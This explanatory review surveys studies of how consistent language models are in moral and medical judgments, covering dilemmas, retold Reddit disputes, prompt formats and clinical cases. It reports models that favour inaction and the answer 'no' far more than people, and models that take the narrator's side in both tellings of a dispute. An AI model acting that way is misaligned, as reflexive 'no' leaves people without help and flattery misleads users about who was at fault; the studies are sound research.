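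In their first study, Cheung and colleagues compared models with 285 people chosen to represent the US population. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Both the models and the people answered 13 moral dilemmas, which set the greater good against a moral rule, and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, more so than people did.

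404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports a similar pattern in the group problems. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. A test that used only problems where the altruistic option was to do nothing would have made the models look almost perfectly altruistic.

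A second study, with 474 people, reversed the questions and found that most of the models, unlike people, were biased towards "no". In an early version of the paper, Cheung and colleagues named GPT-4o as the exception. The third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models, according to 404 Media.

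The bias towards "no" probably arises after a model's initial training on large amounts of text, when the company trains it to behave as a chatbot. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan reports that the chatbot version had strong omission and yes–no biases, while the version with only the initial training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version further trained on data from psychology experiments. Maier, one of the researchers, attributes the biases to training that rewards answers the company and its users consider good. The comparison doesn't establish this, because it covers one family of models and doesn't separate the steps of chatbot training. It does make it unlikely that the biases were simply copied from human writing.

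### Newer models

Newer models still answer "no" to both questions in some dilemmas, though usually a minority. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote 218 pairs of questions for *OMIT the Action*, one of them about a badly injured deer. In one version, a friend is waiting for permission to put the deer down, and the model must say whether to give it. In the other, the friend is about to do it, and the model must say whether to step in. Answering "no" to both lets the deer suffer in the first version and die quickly in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both questions in 18% of pairs, Grok 4.3 in 12% and GLM-4.6 in 25%. GPT-4o, an older model, did so in only 6%, while the worst of the small models reached 55%.

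Lee and colleagues call these answers omission bias, but "no" means doing nothing in both versions, so a model that simply favoured the word "no" would get the same score. They also deliberately chose contentious cases. Their supplementary test covered these four models and one more, and the average for the five fell from 17% to 7.5% in a random sample of their questions.

Some prompts that reduce the bias toward "no" also create a bias toward "yes". When Lee and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model, to reason step by step, the share of pairs in which it answered "no" to both questions fell from 30% to 4%, but the share in which it answered "yes" to both rose from 5% to 23%. The share of consistent pairs rose only from 66% to 73%. Asking models to argue against their first answer before deciding made them answer "no" to both questions more often on average.

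Huang's experiment separates more of the possible causes. Huang put 20 dilemmas, many of them from Cheung and colleagues' materials, to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with various amounts of reasoning, and collected 1.35 million answers. The questions included "Do you approve?" and its reverse, "Do you oppose?", and Huang also swapped the order of "yes" and "no" in the instructions.

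Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had the largest gap. When the instructions said "yes or no", it chose the option with the better overall consequences 91 percentage points less often if that required answering "yes" than if it required "no". Huang attributes 70 points to a preference for the word "no" and 21 to a tendency to choose whichever word came last. If the instructions said "no or yes", the two effects would oppose each other, which implies a gap of about 49 points. In Lee and colleagues' test, Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both versions of a question far less often, so a bias measured with one kind of question may not reliably predict the bias with another.

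Averaging over both orders removes the position effect but leaves any bias towards a particular word or towards agreeing. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning appeared almost unbiased on ordinary yes-or-no questions. When Huang replaced the words with letters ("A" for yes, "B" for no) and balanced both the letters and the order, the model showed a strong tendency to agree with whatever the question proposed (0.42 on a scale with a maximum of 1). A bias towards the word "no" may have hidden this tendency in the ordinary questions. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of changing "approve" to "oppose", the tendency shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Even this more careful test therefore depended partly on its wording.

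More reasoning often helped. It reduced Sonnet 4.5's 91-point gap by 70 points, and Claude Opus 5 showed only small effects at its maximum setting. Still, all 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one statistically significant effect. Huang did not adjust for the number of effects tested, so some of the small effects may be due to chance.

Huang also let the models state a decision in their own words, without labels or a choice between "yes" and "no". Two other models then classified the answers. The two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the answers and never assigned the same answer to opposite sides. The decisions also matched the models' ratings of the options fairly closely, with a typical correlation of 0.87. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of the 23,035 answers, so the models rarely avoided choosing.

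## Everyday disputes retold from another point of view

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel usually tells the story from their own side. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested how much the verdict depends on how the story is told. They took 2,939 posts from early 2025 on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and strangers decide who was in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B, all now old models, judged every version. A model could blame the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or ask for more information. The researchers compared 129,156 of these judgments with each model's usual verdict on the original post.

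Some of the rewrites were surface edits, which changed something trivial. One edit added the sentence "The weather that day was unusually warm for the season" to a post about a relationship. Adding a sentence like that flipped 8.1% of verdicts, deleting a sentence flipped 7.9%, and changing an unimportant detail flipped 6.9%.

Other rewrites added a persuasion cue, a sentence that puts the narrator in a better or worse light. Unfavorable cues, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", flipped 11.6% of verdicts, and favorable cues, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing", flipped 9.1%.

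The point-of-view changes had the largest effect. Retelling posts in the third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts. For example, a post that began "I dated my ex for around 7 months" became a story about "the main person" and "their partner". Keeping the word "I" but removing the forum's slang flipped 21.3%. In this version, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?"

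The table gives the percentage flip rate for each family of changes. The last column shows how often a model did not give the same verdict in all three runs of the unchanged post.

| Model | Surface edits | Persuasion cues | Point of view | Three repeats not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3 | 12.1 | 17.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1 | 10.7 | 22.8 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 27.0 | 13.4 |
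| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.6 | 10.0 | 30.2 | 9.8 |
| All four | 7.5 | 10.8 | 24.3 | 8.3 |

The last column greatly overstates how often repetition alone would flip a verdict. When three repeats split two to one, only one of the three answers differs from the majority verdict used as the reference. The surface edits may therefore have had a small effect of their own. The effect of the point-of-view changes is far too large to be noise.

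Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also report that 37.9% of the dilemmas survived the surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. They don't explain how they counted, but they say elsewhere that 59.0% of dilemmas had no flips under the surface edits, a figure that must cover all four models together. If they used the same rule for both figures, almost two thirds of those stable dilemmas flipped for at least one model when the point of view changed. One flip in eight judgments would be enough to count, and a few of those flips would have happened if the same prompt had simply been repeated. So any one chatbot would not necessarily reverse itself on more than a third of disputes, but a tester who changed only surface details such as the weather would have passed many unstable cases as stable.

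### Is a new narrator only a rewording?

The versions that changed the point of view also changed the question and the answer labels. With the original posts, the prompt named the forum, asked whether the poster was "the asshole" and listed the forum's abbreviations as possible answers. With the slang-free version, it asked for a judgment of fault and offered labels such as "Not_At_Fault". Both versions had the same narrator, yet 21.3% of verdicts flipped. Moving to the third person raised that share by only six percentage points. Much of the apparent effect of the narrator may therefore come from the new question and labels. Some of the differing verdicts were probably legitimate, because a person can be at fault without being an asshole.

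Changing the narrator can also change the evidence about what happened. If a man writes that his ex told him to keep a gaming chair, the only evidence is his own word, and he has an interest in keeping the chair. If an uninvolved narrator reports the same thing, it reads as an established fact. A careful human judge might trust the second account more and reach a different verdict without being inconsistent.

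The rewriting sometimes changed the facts slightly, for example by turning an "ex" into a "partner". Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and found the central conflict intact, but one noticed unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that even a faithful retelling can affect how deliberate an action seems.

This defence is limited because a neutral account typed into a chat window may well have been written by one of the people in the quarrel, and the model has no way of checking. It would be a mistake to treat the story as better established because it says "the main person" instead of "I". A fairer test would state that both sides accept the facts, keep the question and labels the same, and change only the pronouns. If verdicts still flipped at a rate anywhere near 24%, it would be hard to attribute the changes to differences in the evidence.

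The third-person and slang-free versions shifted verdicts from blaming one person towards blaming both or neither. This could be because a neutral telling makes the other person's position easier to see, or because the forum's labels encourage readers to pick a culprit. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. The models' explanations also used more confident wording after a change of point of view, but the difference was less than one word per thousand.

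Some persuasion cues, such as a narrator adding "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", are also evidence, so a verdict that changes in response might be an improvement. Adding that others blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Lines in which narrators defended themselves also raised it, by 1.9 points across all the posts, whereas a model that simply flattered its users would have blamed them less often. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault, but when "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three blamed him.

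### The effect of the answer format

The researchers also kept the stories the same and varied how they asked for a verdict. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on 100 original posts. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the hidden instructions that precede a conversation changed 22.5%, although the researchers also shortened them slightly. That share ranged from 11% for Claude to 39% for GPT-4.1, which had been the most repeatable of the four models.

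Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the format matters more than anything they changed in the stories, but the comparison isn't quite fair. For the format tests, they picked equal numbers of posts from four verdict categories, based on GPT-4.1's verdicts. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, and those verdicts were the most stable. The format sample therefore contained many more fragile cases, which would push up its flip rates. The format clearly matters, but it is uncertain whether it matters more than the point of view.

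In the last format, models received only the post, without instructions, as they would from an ordinary user. Another model sorted the replies into the five verdicts, and 55.0% differed from the verdict given in the original format. That figure is unreliable because the sorting model agreed with each of two human annotators on only about half of a small sample. It was much better at judging whether a reply blamed the narrator, so the more reliable finding is that models blamed narrators much less often. The share of verdicts that put the narrator alone at fault fell from 38.2% in the original format to 9.2% without instructions, and about a fifth of the replies without instructions gave no verdict. Most of the remaining replies offered support and practical advice.

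Someone who pastes in a story and asks for help is likely to get a kinder answer than someone who asks the same model to assign blame. Across all the format changes, 1,715 verdicts changed from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and only 395 changed the other way.

### Which verdicts flip

A model that gives mixed answers to one unchanged post is more likely to change its verdict when the post is rewritten. The researchers asked each model to judge each of 200 posts 15 times. They used one answer as the reference verdict and calculated the entropy of the other 14, scaled so that 1 means an even spread over all five verdicts. They then checked how often the model's verdicts on rewritten versions differed from the reference.

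Huang's formula suggests why entropy and flip rate should be linked, because a small push changes the verdict far more often when a model is almost evenly split than when it clearly favours one side. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data, posts with an entropy of 0.05 (close to unanimity) had a predicted flip rate of 15 to 25%. At an entropy of 0.4 (roughly a 65–35 split between two verdicts), the predicted rate was 35 to 55%.

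The paper gives two different ranges for the strength of this link. Its abstract reports correlations of 0.37 to 0.71 across the four models, while its results section reports a low of 0.23 for GPT-4.1 and a high of 0.49 for DeepSeek. Even a correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in flip rates. Asking the same question several times is an easy way to find doubtful cases, but it will miss many, because answers flipped fairly often even on posts where they had been nearly unanimous.

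Flip rates also varied by type of verdict. Verdicts that blamed nobody flipped 54.0% of the time and those that blamed everybody 50.6%, compared with 29.8% for verdicts that blamed the narrator and 8.9% for those that blamed the other person. The order of these rates is more trustworthy than the numbers, because the rates are too high to fit the overall flip rate of 12.4% and the researchers elsewhere report 30.2% for verdicts that blamed nobody. The order makes sense because a verdict of shared blame or no blame is often a near-tie that a small change can tip towards one side.

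Of all flips, 58% changed whether the model blamed the narrator at all. The share was 78% for Qwen and 28% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's flips more often changed whether the other person shared the blame, which a user may care about less.

### Does reasoning make verdicts steadier?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that reasoning helped little with retold disputes, although more reasoning often reduced the bias towards "no" in Huang's tests. They compared models with and without reasoning on three answer formats: verdict first, explanation first, and instructions moved. Reasoning raised the share of texts that received the same verdict in all three formats from 67.8% to 69.2% for Claude 3.7 and from 58.6% to 61.3% for DeepSeek.

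They also examined what three reasoning models wrote before answering. A model's verdicts agreed across the three formats in 38% of cases when it rechecked its conclusion in all three, and in 76% when it never rechecked. Different models tended to recheck on the same posts, which suggests that hard cases prompted the rechecking, so it probably didn't cause the disagreement.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each model answered 100 moral questions three times in an instant mode, with little or no reasoning, and three times in a thinking mode. Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings with the same meaning. In both modes, every model gave the same majority verdict to both wordings in at least nine of the ten pairs. Thinking did not improve consistency. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1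 gave matching verdicts on all ten pairs in instant mode and on nine in thinking mode, while the other three models had the same number of matches in both modes.

Scores of 0.90 to 1.00 look much better than the older models' flip rates, but ten pairs are too few to support Madur's reading of them as a sign that newer models cope well with paraphrase. A model that flipped on one pair in five would still get all ten right about 11% of the time. A difference of one pair between the two modes is also too small to show that either is more consistent.

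The two modes also differed less than their names suggest. In thinking mode, Claude used an average of 33 tokens of reasoning per answer and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 used 2,639. Switching modes changed the verdict on 1% of questions for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. Where Madur varied only a detail such as a person's nationality or religion, thinking made three of the models more consistent. DeepSeek's verdict varied in three of ten such sets in instant mode and one of ten in thinking mode. These numbers are also small, but they point towards a benefit from thinking.

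Li, Chen and colleagues ran a larger paraphrase test in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026). They gave models small emergencies involving a person or animal in little danger and an object that would soon be damaged, and asked which the model would deal with first. In one, steady rain falls on a dog in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 of these questions, and two other models removed any rewording that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural, which left 262. Four models answered each version four times, with reasoning at its lowest setting.

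Rewording had no statistically reliable effect on how often any of the four models put the living creature first. The rate fell from 14.7% to 11.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and changed less for GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K3. It fell from 78.6% to 73.0% for Jev, a decision model, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10, so a large effect on Jev is still possible.

These are averages over all the questions, so flips in opposite directions could cancel out, and the averages can't show how often a user who rephrased a question would get a different answer. The result is evidence against the idea that any rewording pushes these models in a particular direction, but the questions were simpler than a family quarrel and didn't involve blame.

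The same study has better evidence on how reasoning affects consistency when the text is repeated exactly. Li and colleagues ran each question four times with identical text and measured the share of questions on which a model never switched sides. From the lowest reasoning setting to the highest, that share rose from 25% to 84% for MiniMax M3 and from 65% to 90% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It rose for six of the eight models with adjustable reasoning.

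GPT-5.6 Sol did not improve with more reasoning, sticking to one side in 92.3% of questions both with reasoning off and at the maximum setting. But it put the person or animal first in 31% of its answers with reasoning off and in 2.5% at the maximum setting. Repeatability is therefore a poor guide to what a model will choose, since the two settings were equally repeatable even though they often led to opposite verdicts.

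### Stable profiles

In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues describe the moral profiles of older models as mostly stable. They asked six models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 90 short scenes. The behaviour in each scene broke one kind of moral rule, such as loyalty or fairness. Each model rated the full set five times within five hours, in a different order each time.

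The researchers report two measures of reliability. Cronbach's alpha, which describes the average of five ratings, ranged from 0.84 to 0.94. Those values look excellent, but a user normally gets only one answer. The intraclass correlation describes a single rating, and it was 0.77 for GPT-4 and 0.51 for Gemini. It is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the scenes, while the rest comes from differences between runs. About half of the variation in Gemini's ratings was therefore noise, and for scenes about loyalty almost all of it was.

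Oliver and colleagues never varied the wording, so their study doesn't show how paraphrase or point of view affects the answers. They also told the models beforehand that their answers should reflect consistent patterns of moral reasoning, which may have made the ratings steadier. All six models rated unfairness and harm as worse than disloyalty on average, but a model can keep to that ordering while changing its rating of many individual scenes.

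### Training a model to argue well

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained Gemma 4 4B, a small Google model, on the theory that a model that argues well will also judge well. They used 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*. A logic program confirmed that nobody in the story could fulfil both conflicting duties. The model wrote eight answers at a time to each dilemma, arguing from an assigned school of ethics such as utilitarianism, and then compared its answers in pairs to decide which was better argued.

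Answers that won more of these comparisons earned a higher reward, with a deduction for length. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted a tie if the preference switched. The reward did not depend on reaching the right verdict or on giving the same verdict twice.

Training nevertheless more than halved the model's order flips on ambiguous dilemmas, to 6.6%. The model also became more direct in tests on everyday advice, where the share of replies that hedged fell from 25.5% to 6.2%, by the model's own scoring. Training had favoured words such as "must" and "should", and a model that has learned to commit to an answer may have fewer evenly balanced choices that a change in order could reverse.

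The gain didn't extend to every task. When the trained model judged which of two human-written arguments was better, its choice changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

Training also did little to stop the model from siding with the narrator. The researchers tested it on 1,391 everyday disputes, each in its original form and in a version told from the other side. None of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewrites had switched sides in this way. After training, the model still took the narrator's side in both versions of 44.0% of disputes, barely fewer than before. Unless nobody was to blame, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong. The problem extends beyond this small model. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite earlier work by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which models endorsed both sides in nearly half of such disputes.

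A few worked examples in the prompt did better than training. With four examples chosen to reduce order flips, the untrained model's rate of order flips fell to 2.1%. A different set, chosen to discourage flattery, cut the share of disputes in which the model sided with both narrators from 45.3% to 26.8%. Four examples picked at random also reduced order flips, to 4.3%, but siding with both narrators rose slightly, to 48.8%. Almost any examples seem to reduce order flips, but the examples must be chosen carefully to stop the model from siding with both narrators as often.

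The 26.8% may make the method look better than it is, because the test counts only cases in which the model sides with the narrator both times. A model that blamed the narrator both times would be just as inconsistent but get a perfect score. The examples may have pushed the model in that direction, since they also made it much less comforting. By its own scoring, it validated the user's feelings in 98.1% of replies without the examples and in 3.7% with them.

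The examples had other drawbacks. With them, the model classed 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas as impossible to resolve, compared with 5 without them. The share of replies that accepted the assumptions built into the user's question also rose from 5.2% to 29.0%. The true levels are uncertain because the small model did the scoring. When a larger Google model rescored the replies written without examples, the share accepting the user's assumptions was 54.3% instead of 5.2%.

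## The same clinical question asked again

In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) gave six chatbots four cases, chosen because guidelines give little direction on them and doctors differ. In one, a 58-year-old man is in hospital with heart failure. On the sixth day his haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, is 6.9 grams per decilitre. This is just below the usual transfusion threshold of 7, but the extra fluid from a transfusion could strain his heart.

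In the second case, a woman at high risk of a stroke wants to go home two days after treatment for a bleeding ulcer, and her doctor must decide whether to restart her blood thinner. In the third, a man is recovering from pneumonia, but his kidney test result has worsened slightly, so it is unclear whether he should leave hospital. In the last, a woman has to stop her blood thinner before a procedure, and her doctor must decide whether to "bridge" the gap with a short-acting substitute.

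The researchers asked each question five times in March and April 2025, in a new chat each time. The table gives each chatbot's majority recommendation and how its five answers split.

| Chatbot | Transfuse? | Restart blood thinner? | Send home? | Bridge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No, 4–1 | Yes, 4–1 | Yes, 5–0 | No, 5–0 |
| o1 | Yes, 5–0 | No, 3–2 | No, 5–0 | No, 5–0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No, 3–2 | No, 5–0 | No, 4–1 | No, 5–0 |
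| Grok 3 | Yes, 3–2 | No, 3–2 | Yes, 4–1 | Yes, 3–2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes, 4–1 | Yes, 4–1 | No, 5–0 | No, 3–2 |
| OpenEvidence | Yes, 5–0 | Yes, 5–0 | Yes, 5–0 | No, 5–0 |

Each chatbot answered each case five times, and its recommendation changed at least once in 12 of the 24 combinations of chatbot and case. Two answers drawn at random from the same set of five differed 25% of the time on average.

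The paper scores consistency on a scale from 0 to 1, but with two options and five answers, the score can't fall below 0.60, which represents a 3–2 split. Six of the 24 combinations scored 0.60, so their answers were as divided as possible. Choosing each answer by coin toss would score about 0.69 on average, and the chatbots averaged 0.85.

OpenEvidence, which specialises in medical literature, never changed its recommendation. But it was the only chatbot that didn't mention the second patient's stroke risk, according to the researchers. Gemini advised all five times against sending the third patient home, and consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury.

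The study used four cases, all chosen because they were hard to decide, so it can't show how often chatbots change their medical advice in general. The researchers also counted "I would definitely" and "I would lean toward" as the same recommendation, so some reversals may have been small shifts in a nearly even judgment. In a summary for Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, they say that six doctors would probably have disagreed with each other too. They were more surprised that individual chatbots gave different answers to the same question. They advise clinicians who use chatbots to repeat the question or ask more than one chatbot.

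### Early tests of GPT-4

GPT-4's answers already varied a lot in 2023 tests, even on a task with clear rules. *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* (Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues, 2024) tested it on sorting simulated disaster casualties by urgency, using a simple flowchart that assigns each patient one of four colours. Five doctors wrote nine prompts between them, and the researchers ran each prompt ten times on each of 391 patients, for a total of 35,190 requests.

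They borrowed their method from factories, where engineers check a measuring instrument by having several people measure the same parts repeatedly. Here the patients were the parts and the prompts were the people. The method splits the variation in the answers into three sources:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{patients}} + \sigma^2_{\text{prompts}} + \sigma^2_{\text{repeats}}$$

With a perfect instrument, all the variation in answers would come from real differences between the patients. For GPT-4, patients accounted for 81% of the variation, repeats of the same prompt for 14%, and differences between prompts for about 4%. These shares don't measure how often the answer changed. All ten answers matched in only 49.3% of the combinations of prompt and patient.

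The choice of prompt still affected accuracy, despite its small share of the variation. GPT-4 chose the same colour as the specialists 63.9% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 46.7% to 72.0% depending on the prompt. The prompt that gave the most consistent answers was the second least accurate, at 54.4%.

In another early study, *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, Heston and Lewis (2024) uploaded files of 10,000 simulated patients to ChatGPT (running GPT-4) and had it score their risk of heart trouble in five separate chats. In each chat, ChatGPT chose a weight for every risk factor. The TIMI score, which doctors use, gives one point for each of seven factors, including recent aspirin use. ChatGPT gave aspirin use 0.35 points in three chats, 0.70 in another and −0.35 in the last, where it lowered a patient's risk score instead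 of raising it as in TIMI.

ChatGPT's scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the TIMI scores but differed from them in 45% of cases. They differed from the scores on HEART, a similar checklist, in 48% of cases. Both percentages compare ChatGPT with a standard formula, so they don't measure how often its answer changed between repeats. The researchers did compare the repeats when they gave ChatGPT 44 facts about each patient and no test results. All five chats put the patient in the same broad category of diagnosis, such as heart or lung disease, in only 5% of cases, and at least three did so in 56%.

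The study covers 10,000 patients but tests only five choices of weights. Each chat's weights applied to every patient, so the 50,000 risk scores are not separate judgments. A hospital can also calculate a TIMI score by adding up the points, which gives the same total every time.

### Newer models

Newer models have done much better in some tests. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three chatbots 150 patient questions about breathing problems, then repeated the questions ten days later (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). The two answers were clinically consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1. Unannounced updates between the two rounds may have caused some of the changes.

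In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 short medical-ethics dilemmas, three times each, at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same yes-or-no answer all three times in every case it answered, GPT-5 in 95%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 90% and DeepSeek-R1 in 85%. Llama 3 8B, a small older model, also scored 100%, but this may partly reflect a tendency to answer no, since it approved only 17% of the proposed actions, compared with about 40% for the others.

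The results are worse for cancer treatment. Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, used 107 cases of cancer of the pancreas or bile ducts that a team of specialists at a Korean hospital had discussed. They gave each case to four models, four times each, and asked them to choose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiation, surveillance and further tests. The table shows, in percent, how often two answers to the same case differed and how often the models agreed with the specialists.

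| Model | Two answers differ | First answer agrees with team | Average of four answers | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.2 | 72.9 | 64.3 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5 | 68.2 | 62.9 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.9 | 67.3 | 72.4 | 74.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.0 | 48.6 | 59.3 | 66.3 |

If the researchers had asked each question only once, they would have ranked GPT-4o first and Gemini third. Gemini came first over four answers. Using each model's most common answer seems to improve agreement by two to seven points over the average, but the researchers left out cases with no single most common answer, which were probably the harder ones.

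Agreement with the team is also a weak test. The specialists chose chemotherapy for 77 of the 107 patients, so recommending it for everyone would have matched their choices 72% of the time while giving the same answer every time.

A model's answers can differ in more ways when it writes a full treatment plan than when it chooses from five options. In *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)*, Asoglu, Kose and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5 three times in one day for complete plans for 242 patients with gynaecological cancers. The core recommendations were identical all three times for only 37.2% of patients. They differed most often on the choice of drug treatment, followed by surgery. The plans still averaged 4.06 out of 5 for similarity, so many of the differences must have been partial.

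Newer models aren't always more consistent than older ones. In *Guideline‐augmented prompting improves comparative preference and response consistency*, GPT-5.2 was fully consistent over three answers on 66.7% of questions about anaesthesia for orthopaedic surgery, and GPT-4o on 80.4%. Adding clinical guidelines to the prompt raised GPT-5.2's rate to 80.4% but barely changed GPT-4o's. The margins of error overlap, so both the difference between the models and GPT-5.2's improvement could be due to chance.

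### Wrong 30 times out of 30

Repeating a question can't expose a mistake that a model makes every time. For *Evaluating the influence of prompt formulation on the reliability and repeatability* (2025), Freire, Santamaría Laorden and colleagues put 30 questions about dental implants to GPT-4 in March 2024. They asked each question 30 times on its own and 30 times with an instruction to answer accurately and directly, as a specialist would. Two specialists graded all 1,800 answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and a third settled their disagreements.

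One question was about the most commonly reported complication of titanium base abutments, a type of connector between an implant and the replacement tooth. All 60 answers were incorrect, 30 without the instruction and 30 with it. A dentist who asked several times to be safe would have become more confident in a wrong answer.

On another question, about the best material for certain restorations at the back of the mouth, all 30 answers were only partly correct without the instruction and fully correct with it. But the instruction cut the number of correct answers from 30 to 11 on a question about what determines the precision of one 3D-printing method. Overall, it raised the share of correct answers from 71% to 78%.

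The experiment measured how often the model received the same grade, not how often it gave the same answer. GPT-4 could have named several different wrong complications and still received 30 identical grades.

### Why the studies disagree

The review *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* cites one study in which ChatGPT was fully consistent on 32% of breast cancer cases and another in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent on 100% of head and neck cancer cases. Differences in the models and cases explain part of this gap. GPT-4's answers varied a great deal on Franc and colleagues' casualties, but according to *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, it gave patients with heart-valve disease the same recommendation in all ten runs.

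The studies also measure consistency in different ways. In *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity* (2025), Rossettini, Bargeri and colleagues asked six chatbots nine questions about back pain that spreads to the leg, three times each. They compared the wording of each chatbot's repeated answers using plagiarism software. The answers typically shared between 26% and 68% of their text, which the researchers rated from unacceptable to questionable. But when two reviewers classified what each answer recommended, such as "should do" or "do not do", the three answers mostly agreed, with kappas from 0.70 to 1.

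Comparing grades can hide a change in the recommendation, as it may have done in the dental-implant study. It can also suggest a change when the advice stayed the same but one answer left out a detail. For decisions about patients, it is most useful to count how often the recommended action changes.

The number of repetitions matters too, especially if a study reports how often all the answers matched. Suppose a model recommends surgery 80% of the time for a certain patient and chemotherapy 20% of the time. All the answers will match 68% of the time with two repetitions, 52% with three, and only 11% with ten. A study with three repetitions therefore has about an even chance of finding the model perfectly consistent on that patient. The expected flip rate between pairs of answers doesn't depend on the number of repetitions.

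Small studies also give imprecise estimates. In *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome*, Abdessater, Touma Sawaya and colleagues (2026) asked each of 16 questions about a rare urological condition twice and report that 14 of the answers kept the same grade. That result is compatible with a true rate of unchanged grades anywhere from about 62% to 98%. It also conflicts with the paper's table of grades, which implies that at least three grades changed.

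### What average accuracy leaves out

AI systems can now be more accurate than doctors on difficult diagnoses. In October 2026, Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that its system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with access to reference materials. Both had to question a simulated patient and order tests. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

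Ordinary chatbots also give acceptable advice most of the time. In Xiao and colleagues' test, specialists accepted 88.0% of ChatGPT-5.5's first answers, 81.3% of Gemini's and 74.0% of Grok's. But on questions that called for emergency care, the three chatbots recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 8%, 16% and 22% of answers, respectively.

None of these averages shows what would happen if one patient's case went through the system twice. A model that is right 80% of the time might always be right about 80 patients in a hundred and always wrong about the other 20, so repeating a case would never change whether its answer was right. Or it might have an 80% chance of being right each time it is asked about any patient, in which case one of the two answers would be right and the other wrong 32% of the time.

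Asking five times and taking the majority answer would not improve accuracy in the first case. In the second, it would raise accuracy from 80% to 94%, assuming that each patient has one right and one wrong option and that the answers are independent.

Real models fall in between. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, GPT-3.5 scored between 60% and 62% on all five attempts, but only 67% to 79% of its answers stayed the same between attempts. *Evaluating the performance of ChatGPT-4 on the United Kingdom Medical Licensing Assessment* (Lai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT gave different answers to 19.9% of questions over three attempts.

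The same thing can happen with patients. In *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, ChatGPT judged the urgency of 140 out of 150 messages correctly in each of two rounds. Between the rounds, its score fell from 49 to 46 on non-urgent messages and rose from 46 to 49 on emergencies. Its judgments of at least six messages must have changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, although the total stayed the same.

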